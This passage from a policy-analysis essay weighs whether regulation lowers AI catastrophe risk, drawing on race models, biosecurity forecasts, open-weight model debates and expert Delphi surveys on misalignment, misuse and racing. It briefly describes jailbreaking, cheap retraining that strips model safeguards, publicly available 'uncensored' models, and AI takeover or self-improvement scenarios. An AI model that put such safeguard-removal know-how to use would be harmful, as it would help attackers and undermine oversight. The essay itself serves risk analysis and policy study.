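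In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, but also a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that one company might be unable to provide some of the old policy's protections, such as a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers. A RAND report described that standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company with no rivals would still have ambiguous tests and be unable to meet the security standard. The press coverage put more weight on competition. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

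The same announcement contains some evidence that spending money can make AI safer. Anthropic said it had introduced an earlier set of protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at reasonable cost. This shows that a company under competitive pressure can take some precautions. But because those protections are mostly against misuse, they don't show that money and time would solve alignment.

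In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be for use if slowing down ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

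*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI lab employees who signed an open letter said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Companies have an obvious interest in this claim because it excuses them from trying to slow down. The letter is somewhat better evidence than a corporate statement because its signatories were asking for a system that could restrain their own employers. But thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees therefore probably didn't need much courage to sign it.

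Companies can sometimes pause even when their rivals don't, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did that summer. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face hack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described pausing some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

The race models predict that companies will take some precautions voluntarily. Even in the example with two bitter rivals, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, because a disaster would harm the team that caused it. A company whose own system has just attacked an outside business has strong private reasons to pause and investigate. But the models also predict that companies will pause too rarely and restart too soon. To test that, we would need to see what a company does when pausing could make it lose the lead, or when the danger is less embarrassing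 and falls mostly on other people.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations the policy lists. A rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on such statements. A law would give the rival more assurance, at least about companies the law covers.

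### Rivals outside the law's reach

The floor cut the risk from 60% to 20% because it applied to every competitor. If it binds only one of two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, that team moves to a safety level of 0.8 while the other stays at 0.4. The bound team then wins only 18% of the time, and the probability of disaster falls only to 53%. Most of the benefit disappears because the law makes the safer team likely to lose.

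A law that binds only some developers can also increase the risk. Suppose a domestic company leads a foreign rival by 0.5 in capability. The company's safety level is 0.4, and the rival's is 0.2. The domestic company wins, and the risk is 60%. A domestic safety floor of 0.6 would leave the company narrowly ahead and lower the risk to 40%. With a floor of 0.8, the rival would win and the risk would rise to 80%. The strictest floor that helps is just under 0.7, the rival's safety level plus the domestic company's lead. A legislature that wants a higher floor must either increase the lead or bring the rival under a similar rule.

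If effort achieves only a tenth of full safety, the safety floor that makes the developer following it lose the race raises the risk only from 96% to 98%. Optimists about alignment therefore have the most to gain from a floor that binds everyone, just as they have the most to fear from a careless rival.

The number of such rivals is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. The count probably overstates the number of serious competitors, since few research programmes can pay for the largest training runs. American companies and officials worry mainly about China, where, according to Axios, developers of models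 that anyone can download are closing the gap. But Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers depend on American advances. If slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones, the American lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay.

A smaller lead can raise or lower the danger. Stafford and colleagues found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is weak, the laggard holds off using a risky technology until it catches up. A law that let it catch up would then increase the danger. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a version it doesn't understand while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. An expert's forecast for a domestic law may therefore depend on how desperate they think the Chinese government would be if it were losing.

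Rivals under different governments might restrain each other even without a law that binds them both. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Self-interest alone can keep both sides to such a pact, but when the rewards of winning are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A government that hopes to trade its lead for a rival's restraint therefore has to consider how much of that lead its own law will use up before negotiations begin.

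## What rules add when the danger is misuse

Someone who wants to do harm with AI usually depends on things that other people control. To start an epidemic with a chatbot's help, an attacker must gain access to a capable model, get it to help, buy genetic material, make a virus in a laboratory and release it before the police intervene. Rules can interfere with any of these steps even if nobody knows how to align a very capable AI system.

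Regulators also have better odds against misuse, because an attacker has to get past every barrier. Against a misaligned system, the testing law considered earlier prevented a catastrophe only if four steps in a row succeeded, so if each step had worked half the time, the law would have prevented about 6% of catastrophes. Against misuse, three barriers that each stop half of the attackers who reach them would together stop 87.5% of attackers. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that attackers who get past one barrier are no better than the rest at getting past the next, when skilled attackers are more likely to get that far.

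### Barriers in the model and in the laboratory

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, described how AI companies can guard against misuse. They can filter hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor inputs and outputs, and restrict users who keep asking about biohazards. Casper thinks these measures together make a closed-weight model (one whose developer controls all access to it) very secure against misuse, though not perfectly so.

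Refusal training needs some alignment, because the model must follow its developer's wishes when a user wants something else and disguises the request. Casper says the best versions usually take over a million hours of processor time to find ways to trick the model and train it to resist them. But the method only has to work on models that people might misuse now or soon. If it fails, the other barriers remain, such as a separate monitor that can block dangerous answers.

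Filtering the training data relies on alignment even less. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) argued that better alignment techniques might help, but that a failure in pandemic biology would be too harmful to risk depending on them. It proposed removing the publications most relevant to causing mass death, since a model cannot disclose information it lacks. Filtering also limits legitimate uses, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone make a pathogen.

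The remaining barriers are physical. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that a biological design produced with AI is only a digital prediction. To turn it into a virus, an attacker would probably order synthetic nucleic acids, the DNA or RNA that specialist companies make to a customer's specification. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this stage "a key choke point". A company can check whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

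American policy encourages such screening through funding conditions. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, executive orders from both Biden and Trump required recipients of federal funding to buy only from services that screen. The article calls for a legal duty to screen, with the same rules across countries so that buyers cannot exploit gaps between them. A proposal published by Harvard's Belfer Center would cover every order longer than 50 nucleotides, including those from private companies, and require suppliers to verify their customers. It would also set up a central system to look for buyers who split a dangerous sequence among several orders, and require a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment.

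That licence avoids the problem with licences for advanced AI, because a regulator can find out whether a buyer runs a real laboratory even if it cannot tell whether a model is aligned.

### What biosecurity experts expect from safeguards

In a study published in 2025 and summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, known as superforecasters, how much measures like these would help. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised it under various assumptions about what large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) could do.

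| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards required the most advanced models to be closed-weight and protected against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. They also included laws in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures lowered the median forecast by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. AI had raised the median forecast from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards removed 89% of that increase.

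If these annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

Few other forecasts show so large an effect from specific measures. Lifland's estimates for Plan A and its alternatives were one person's judgments about broad strategies that governments could carry out in many ways. In the biology study, dozens of people made forecasts about measures concrete enough to write into law. Their forecasts with and without the safeguards assumed the same AI abilities, so the difference between the two is closer to a true policy effect.

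The earlier worked example assumed that a mandate removed 40% of misuse risk. With the 68% figure instead, the expert who blamed haste and misuse would expect the mandate to lower total risk by 10.7 points rather than 8.2. The estimate of the expert who blamed unsolved alignment would rise less, from 2.6 points to 3.2, because only 2 of that expert's 20 points of risk came from misuse. The gap between the two experts' estimates would therefore widen from 5.6 points to 7.5.

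However, the figure should not be applied to misuse in general. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than the catastrophes in that example, and the attackers most able to cause something worse may be states that can make their own DNA. The forecast also covers a whole package of measures, so a legislature cannot use it to estimate the effect of screening alone. Finally, the experts assumed that the measures were in force, but a real law would have gaps, and it would add less where companies already screen orders or protect their models.

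Some of the experts worked at biosecurity think tanks and may favor policies their own field proposed. But the superforecasters also expected the measures to reduce the risk substantially. Because the study was about biology, it does not show whether the same people would expect less from rules against misaligned AI.

### How much risk is there to remove?

A safeguard against AI-assisted attacks can prevent only as many attacks as AI would have made possible, and the experts have found that number hard to predict. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists on the laboratory test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

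Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about work in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the LLM group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

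In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the median forecast from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with LLMs. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey defined an outbreak slightly differently, as one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases.

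The change is small, and few people in the trial succeeded. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without LLMs and four with them, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Newer models may also help more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because an attacker needs practical skill as well as good instructions.

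Parry and colleagues give no new estimate for safeguards, but their results suggest that safeguards would matter most if LLMs greatly increased novices' success rate. If a future trial found that LLMs raised that rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study's influenza scenario. If safeguards removed 89% of the increase over a 0.3% baseline in both cases, they would lower the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points in the first case and by about 0.9 points in the second. The forecasters expected LLMs to help less than in either case, with a median forecast of a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

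Luca Righetti of GovAI used a different method to estimate the danger from lone attackers and very small groups. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he multiplied the number of people with relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, avoid being stopped and want to try, and then by the chance that an attack would become an epidemic. He assumed that AI would enable a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and would also help attackers plan. Under these assumptions, the annual risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% without new safeguards.

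Righetti's 90% range for that last figure is 0.15% to 13%, and eleven reviewers gave a median of 0.6%. He names several safeguards that could substantially reduce the risk, including data filtering and controlled access to models, but does not quantify their effect. His work therefore supports the claim that AI could add a good deal of risk, but it does not provide an independent check on the 0.4% forecast.

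### Models that anyone can download

The institute assumed in its forecast that the most advanced models would be closed-weight. But many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run or alter the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that these open-weight models are rapidly closing the performance gap with closed-weight ones, that nobody can recall them after release, and that users can bypass their built-in safeguards.

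Casper told the Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that open models reliably trail closed ones by about six months. He expected an open model to match the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen a harmful skill costs at most a few thousand dollars. An attacker may not need to retrain one, since Casper says about 15,000 such "uncensored" models are already publicly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

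Casper expects most of the danger of a major attack to come from open models and from closed models whose developers protect them poorly. A law could greatly reduce the danger from the poorly protected closed models by holding every company to the standard of the best. Open models are harder to address because most of the safeguards Casper lists depend on the developer's control. A developer can't monitor conversations on an attacker's own computer or ban the user. Filtering the training data is more durable, since the model still lacks the removed knowledge after it is downloaded. An attacker could try to train the model on the removed papers, but would have to know which ones mattered and find them.

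The forecast does not show how much of the 0.85-point reduction depends on keeping models closed, but invented numbers can illustrate the possibilities. Suppose model safeguards stop 70% of the attacks that AI would otherwise make possible, and screening stops 60% of the rest. Together they stop 88% of these attacks, which lowers the risk from 1.25% to about 0.4%, the level the experts predicted. If an equally capable open model makes the safeguards useless, screening alone leaves the risk at about 0.7%. If that model also helps attackers evade screening, which then stops only 30% of attacks, the risk is nearly 1%.

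A law that kept only the most advanced models closed would let developers openly release a model with a dangerous ability as soon as better models existed, perhaps half a year after the ability first appeared. To do more than delay attackers, the law would have to forbid the open release of any model with that ability, however old. Evaluators could test for the ability before release by removing the model's safeguards, as an attacker would. This is easier than looking for hidden intentions, but the law would have to reach developers in other countries, including China.

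Governments may be willing to restrict some models. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. One such restriction would be much narrower than the general requirement in the biology study. When the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models that June, the order could work because Anthropic controlled access. An order made after an open release would come too late. A ban on open release would also lose benefits that the policy effect leaves out. *Beyond the Binary*, for example, credits open models with enabling breakthrough research.

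Even a complete ban on dangerous open chatbots would not cover specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological material, which the institute's study of LLMs also left out. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats these tools as a separate threat because future versions could help someone make a pathogen more harmful. Some of these tools are already open source, including RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool that came out in December 2025 and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*.

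Anyone who expects dangerous biological abilities to spread through open models should rely more on screening than on safeguards inside chatbots. According to Transformer's article, adequate screening is unlikely to be in place before high-risk models are widely available. If so, the six months of delay that model safeguards can provide are valuable mainly as time to pass and enforce a screening law.

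Controlling physical materials would not prevent cyberattacks, because an attacker with a capable open model can break into a computer system without ordering any. Rules would have to control the model before its release or make the targets more secure. Biology is probably a favourable case for regulation, so it is worth comparing with the ratings for weapons and cyberattacks in a 2026 Delphi study, which surveyed experts in several rounds.

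## What surveys say about mitigations for each kind of risk

If experts think unsolved alignment defeats most safeguards, they should expect mitigations to reduce the risk from misalignment less than the risks from misuse and racing. The biology forecasts couldn't test this because they covered only one kind of danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, with and without mitigations. The experts expected mitigations to help most against racing, which fits this reasoning, but about as much against misalignment as against misuse.

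### Two scenarios for 24 risks

Experts in a Delphi study see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This one ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. They came from 37 countries and, to qualify, needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective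 efforts" to address the risks.

Five of the 24 risks matter most here. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, so it is closest to misuse. "Misalignment" covers AI systems that act against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. "Competitive dynamics" is a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what a system is able to do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Power centralisation" is the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI.

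| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | about 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | about 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | about 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | about 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | about 7% | 58% |

The probabilities are averages across the experts who rated each risk. Because of rounding, the relative reductions could be off by a few percentage points, and the one for misalignment is between 44% and 50%. The estimates are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals under business as usual of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. This uncertainty is too large to conclude from the reductions of 47% and 43% that misalignment is easier to mitigate than misuse, but the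 panel's averages provide no evidence that it is much harder.

These figures would nearly eliminate the disagreement in the worked example. There, the expert who blamed unsolved alignment expected a mandate to remove 2.6 of 20 points of risk, and the one who blamed haste and misuse expected it to remove 8.2. If mitigations instead removed 47% of all misalignment risk, whatever its cause, and 43% of misuse risk, the first expert would expect a reduction of 9.3 points and the second 9.0, even though they divided the risk differently.

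### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting probability has more room to fall. Comparing relative reductions largely corrects for this, as does comparing risks that start at nearly the same level. Competitive dynamics, misalignment and power centralisation all start between 16.6% and 18%, but fall by about 10, 8 and 7 percentage points respectively. Environmental harm seems to have fallen by only 5 points, from the 17% reported in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* to the panel's estimate of 12% with mitigations. The 17% figure needs some caution because the article misreports which risk most worried the panel. Differences in starting probability can't explain why these four risks fell by such different amounts.

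A more serious problem is that the second scenario names no policies. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a share of GDP to spend on safety, would anchor people on numbers that meant little to them. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages. Pragmatic mitigations could include a mandate, such as the EU AI Act with better enforcement, but also a large programme of alignment research, which isn't a mandate.

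The experts may also have applied a general discount without thinking about any specific measure. Besides the probability of catastrophe, the researchers calculated an average severity for each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. With mitigations, this average fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks, including risks as different as environmental damage and fraud. Someone who believed that efforts help somewhat and slightly lowered each estimate would produce a similar pattern.

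Experts in the biology study assessed named safeguards, and the median expert expected them to remove 68% of the risk of a large epidemic. The Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks was lower, at 43%, perhaps because its experts had weaker measures in mind or because cyberattacks are harder to prevent. One panellist thought AI-related cyberattacks from states and other groups would be "a permanent fixture".

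The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each row of the table comes from a different, though overlapping, group. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 68 in competitive dynamics. People who study misalignment may worry about it more than other experts do. They may also have more faith in the methods their field is developing. If so, a single group rating all the risks might have expected less from mitigations against misalignment.

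The panel as a whole may also be more worried than most specialists. In the two recruitment channels where the researchers could track responses, 163 of the 826 invited experts took part. Only nine panellists said they worked for frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. This casts more doubt on the 17% and the 21% than on the relative reductions, because doubling every estimate would leave the relative reductions unchanged.

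### What kind of misalignment did the experts have in mind?

The claim is about very capable AI that nobody knows how to align, but the Delphi question covers much more. Its misalignment category combines unsolved-alignment risk, from systems that nobody could have aligned, with the misalignment part of skipped-safety risk, from systems that a developer neglected to align.

If mitigations removed 5% of unsolved-alignment risk and 50% of skipped-safety risk, as in the worked example, skipped safety would have to make up about 93% of misalignment risk for the total to fall by 47%. The panel's averages are consistent with a belief that the share is close to that, but also with a belief that pragmatic efforts, which could include research, would help a good deal even where no method exists yet.

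In the example, the mandate removed only 10% of misalignment risk for the expert who blamed unsolved alignment, but 42% for the one who blamed haste. So the panel's views, on average, seem much closer to the second expert's.

The estimates also cover only catastrophes that happen by September 2030. An expert who thinks aligning a superintelligence will be extremely hard may not expect one to exist by then. Such an expert would be estimating the danger from weaker systems, whose faults developers might find and correct with existing methods. Suppose the expert puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40% but expects nearly all of that danger to come after 2030. The expert could then tell the Delphi researchers that mitigations would halve misalignment risk while believing the same mitigations would be almost useless later.

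The short deadline also means a rule that only postponed a disaster from early 2030 to 2031 would count as preventing it.

The threshold for catastrophe is also low. A faulty AI system that caused $100 billion in financial losses would qualify, though that is far from extinction. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI-related harms already exceeded that amount in a year. Ordinary precautions, such as limits on what an AI system may do without approval, might prevent a very expensive accident even if they could not restrain a system that was trying to take control.

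Some panellists did make the argument that the claim relies on. The paper's supplement reproduces the feedback on misalignment that experts saw in the third round, including an AI-written summary of their comments. According to this summary, the dominant view of pragmatic mitigations was sceptical. One expert thought they would reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount", and another wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how AI systems come to have goals. Other experts doubted that AI systems have goals of their own.

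These comments sound more pessimistic than a reduction of nearly half. However, the feedback page lists only twelve comments, and the people who wrote them may not be typical of the 125 with relevant expertise. An expert could also be pessimistic about misalignment and still expect a large fall in the probability of catastrophe. One commenter thought mitigations would lower that probability but severe misalignment would remain probable. On the study's scale, a "severe" outcome can involve up to a million deaths.

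An average can hide the kind of disagreement the claim describes. Suppose a quarter of the experts put the risk from misalignment at 40% and expect mitigations to lower it to 32%, a relative reduction of 20%. Suppose the rest put it at about 9.3% and expect it to fall to 1.3%, a relative reduction of 86%. The panel's average would fall from 17% to 9%, as the actual average did. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement. We would need individual answers to tell whether the experts who expect the least from mitigations also think alignment is hardest.

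### Why racing fell most

Competitive dynamics had the largest relative reduction of any risk in the table, which fits the argument that a rule binding every developer can remove the pressure to cut corners. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument for regulation, liability or mandatory insurance.

But the wording of the second scenario may account for part of the fall. The experts had to assume that organisations and governments were making sensible efforts to reduce the risks. A dangerous race is largely a situation in which they don't make such efforts, so this assumption removes some of the racing problem. It doesn't make an AI system aligned, or make criminals and terrorists less willing to attack.

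Racing might itself prevent the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker regulation, or to offer self-regulation that may fail. The panel gave "governance failure", meaning regulation that can't keep up with AI, about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. An expert who expects governments to fail in this way could accept the estimated 58% reduction for racing and still doubt that it will happen.

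The 24 risks also overlap, so the reductions can't simply be added up. If a hurried company released a misaligned system and a million people died, an expert could attribute the deaths to competitive dynamics, misalignment, or perhaps dangerous capabilities. Some of the 10-point reduction for competitive dynamics may therefore also be counted in the misalignment row. The researchers didn't ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would occur.

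Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk was. They suggest that a risk that is catastrophic but cannot be mitigated might call for a different response, such as a moratorium on frontier development. Someone who believes misalignment is such a risk would need a third scenario, with an enforced halt, to express that view.

### Ratings of specific measures

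Other surveys named the measures but asked for ratings instead of probabilities. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take. The experts rated how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible.

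Loss of control over AI was not among the four, although the researchers recruited partly from the field of AI safety. The survey therefore can't show whether experts expect these measures to work less well against misaligned AI than against weapons. That comparison would have been interesting for some of the 27 measures. One of them, restricting risky abilities such as setting new goals or carrying out long tasks alone, could limit the damage from a misaligned system even if nobody knew how to align it.

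The survey shows whether experts think a measure's value depends on the kind of risk. The researchers picked eight priority measures and reported the range of agreement on each across the four areas.

| Measure | Lowest agreement in any risk area | Highest agreement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% | 33 |
| Red lines that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% | 27 |
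| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% | 25 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Company risk committees and similar structures | 59% | 79% | 20 |
| Outside checks of a company's testing | 63% | 83% | 20 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% | 9 |

The ranking by gap makes sense because a filter blocks particular kinds of content, so it should work much better against some harms than others, while a whistleblower can report almost any kind of wrongdoing. These experts evidently considered how a measure would work against a specific danger, which supports the general idea that what someone thinks will cause a disaster affects what they expect from a policy. We can't tell from the ranking where misalignment would fall in the range.

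Readers also can't infer the size of a policy's effect from these percentages. If 87% of experts agree that audits would effectively reduce a risk, each might expect a reduction of 5% or of 50%. A measure that every expert considers slightly useful would score higher than one that half expect to be decisive and half expect to fail.

Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the measures were legally required, that companies carried them out well and that competent regulators supervised them. These assumptions help isolate what a measure could achieve, but they exclude many of the reasons a real law might fail. The high score for incident reporting may partly reflect these assumptions. It may also reflect the choice of risks, since biased decisions and failures of critical services are recurring harms, which suit reporting.

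The lead author and two of his colleagues worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing leading AI systems. About 8% of the experts came from industry, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. A panel with more company staff might have been less enthusiastic about outside audits.

### When the same measures look unpromising

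RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, got a very different answer. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 24 US-based experts. In January and February 2025, the panel considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give AI developers reasons to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. It rated most of them uncertain on both desirability and feasibility.

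The panel rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising measures, and rewards for finding and disclosing risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising. It thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and it grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories over successive rounds.

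This result could be consistent with the earlier survey, even though third-party audits were among the three measures that stood out there. Suppose an expert thinks that well-run audits would prevent 30% of the catastrophes in question, but that there is only a 20% chance that the United States will require audits and run them well. That expert would agree that audits are effective and also call them unpromising, because the expected reduction in catastrophes is only 6%. Nearly all of the experts in the European-focused survey said that audits were technically feasible, which means that somebody could carry them out, not that Congress would require them.

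RAND's panel did not rank mandatory standards ahead of voluntary ones, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that racing is the main problem and that binding rules are the remedy. But the panel considered feasibility as well as effectiveness, so its members may share that view and still have concluded that a weak standard that companies adopt is better than a strong one that never becomes law.

The ranking doesn't measure views on misalignment in particular, because Romanosky and colleagues treat cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control together as catastrophic harms. A participant who disliked mandatory audits might have thought no auditor could detect a misaligned system, or might have distrusted federal agencies.

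Some of the panel's pessimism about feasibility may already be out of date, but only at the state level. Illinois enacted mandatory audits about a year and a half after the panel met. This fits the researchers' advice to expect progress from states and voluntary action rather than from the federal government.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Policy-conditional forecasts come closest to the evidence needed for the claim. In 2023 the online forecasting platform Metaculus produced several at a two-day workshop it organised with the Future of Life Institute. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus reported the medians and cautioned against treating them as fully authoritative.

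The most relevant forecasts were about recursive self-improvement rather than catastrophe. Participants estimated the probability that AI agents, built from a language model and the software around it, would improve that software themselves. Their estimate was 90% with no rule to stop it, 67% if regulators restricted how other software could use models through an API, and 60% if there were also a ban on openly releasing powerful American models.

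Most of the 23-point fall, from 90% to 67%, may be due to the ban rather than to API restrictions. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027 and gave both measures together a 5% chance, so the ban would accompany API restrictions in about five of every seven cases. For the forecasts to be consistent, the probability of self-improvement with API restrictions alone would have to be about 84%, only 6 points below the figure with no restrictions. Medians from a handful of people need not be this consistent. Still, a forecast that is conditional on one policy can include the effects of another that tends to accompany it.

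The workshop also illustrates why a conditional forecast can make a useful law look harmful. Participants gave US limits on computing power a 10% chance of becoming law by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI disaster happened first. If the chance of such a disaster was 30%, someone who learned that the limits had become law should raise their estimate of the chance that a disaster had occurred to about 56%, even if they thought the limits were an excellent idea.

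How much the restrictions would lower the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous self-improvement would make the world, which in turn depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose an optimist thinks self-improvement would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, and a pessimist thinks it would raise it to 65%. If the restrictions did make self-improvement 23 percentage points less likely, the optimist should expect them to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 point and the pessimist by about 14.

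Here the pessimist expects more from the rule because it would work like a small, targeted moratorium, though legally it might look like an ordinary restriction on how companies provide their models.

Workshop participants also identified a way that limiting computing power could make racing worse, by increasing the number of competitors. They thought there was a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030, rising to 68% if the government limited computing power, since the leaders could no longer use bigger computers to pull ahead. The group that discussed this still thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm. The Delphi panel's estimate of a large reduction in risk from competitive dynamics assumes that mitigations are well chosen, and this example suggests that some well-meant ones might not be.

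There are few of these forecasts, and they are old. The participants were reacting to early AI agents such as Auto-GPT, and they gave only a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. Open models passed that level well before then. If the participants underestimated how fast capabilities would spread, they may also have overestimated how much a restriction on a few American companies could achieve.

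## Whether an expert's view of alignment predicts their policy estimates

To find out whether the experts who think alignment is hardest also expect the least from a mandate, a researcher would have to ask each expert how hard alignment is, how much risk would remain under a particular policy, and why. None of the surveys described so far asked all three questions, and those below cover only some of them.

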